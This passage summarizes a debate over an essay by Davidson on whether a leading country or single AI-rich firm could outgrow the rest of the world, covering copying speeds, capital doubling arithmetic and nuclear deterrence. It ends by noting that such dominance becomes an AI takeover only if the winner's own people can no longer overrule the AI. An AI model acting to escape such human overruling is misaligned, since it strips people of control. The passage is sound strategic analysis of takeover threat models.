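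In the replies to Forethought's essay, a commenter who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario argued that other countries would copy the leader's products too slowly to keep up. If AI made progress a hundred times faster in one country, human engineers elsewhere would still take months to understand each new product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that the imitators would have AI too. Copying should be easier than inventing, and faster AI should speed up both. The commenter accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but expected the leader to keep its best systems for itself. Davidson then conceded that Germany might be unable to catch up if it had to rely on AI six months behind the frontier.

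They still disagreed about how long the leader's advantage would last. Davidson expects improvements in software to slow eventually, which would let others obtain AI about as good as the leader's while there were still factories to build. The commenter expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by then. Neither can settle this by looking at earlier revolutions, because none involved machines that could do the research.

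A single firm would have further to go. Davidson imagines one that alone has the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the firm's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would overtake everyone else:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

If the firm's money doubled only once a year, it would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. Davidson first thought a doubling time of about a year was realistic just after AGI arrived. Replies persuaded him to start the scenario later, when the firm's AI would be much better. He now finds the scenario more plausible but would still bet against it. For example, ASML could refuse to help without a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with a competitor. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

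Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected, much as Assadi does, that economic dominance isn't control if rivals have nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons eventually. That is possible, but it would take a military breakthrough as well as an economic one. Even then, the winner would be a country or a firm, and this would be an AI takeover only if the winner's own people could no longer overrule the AI.
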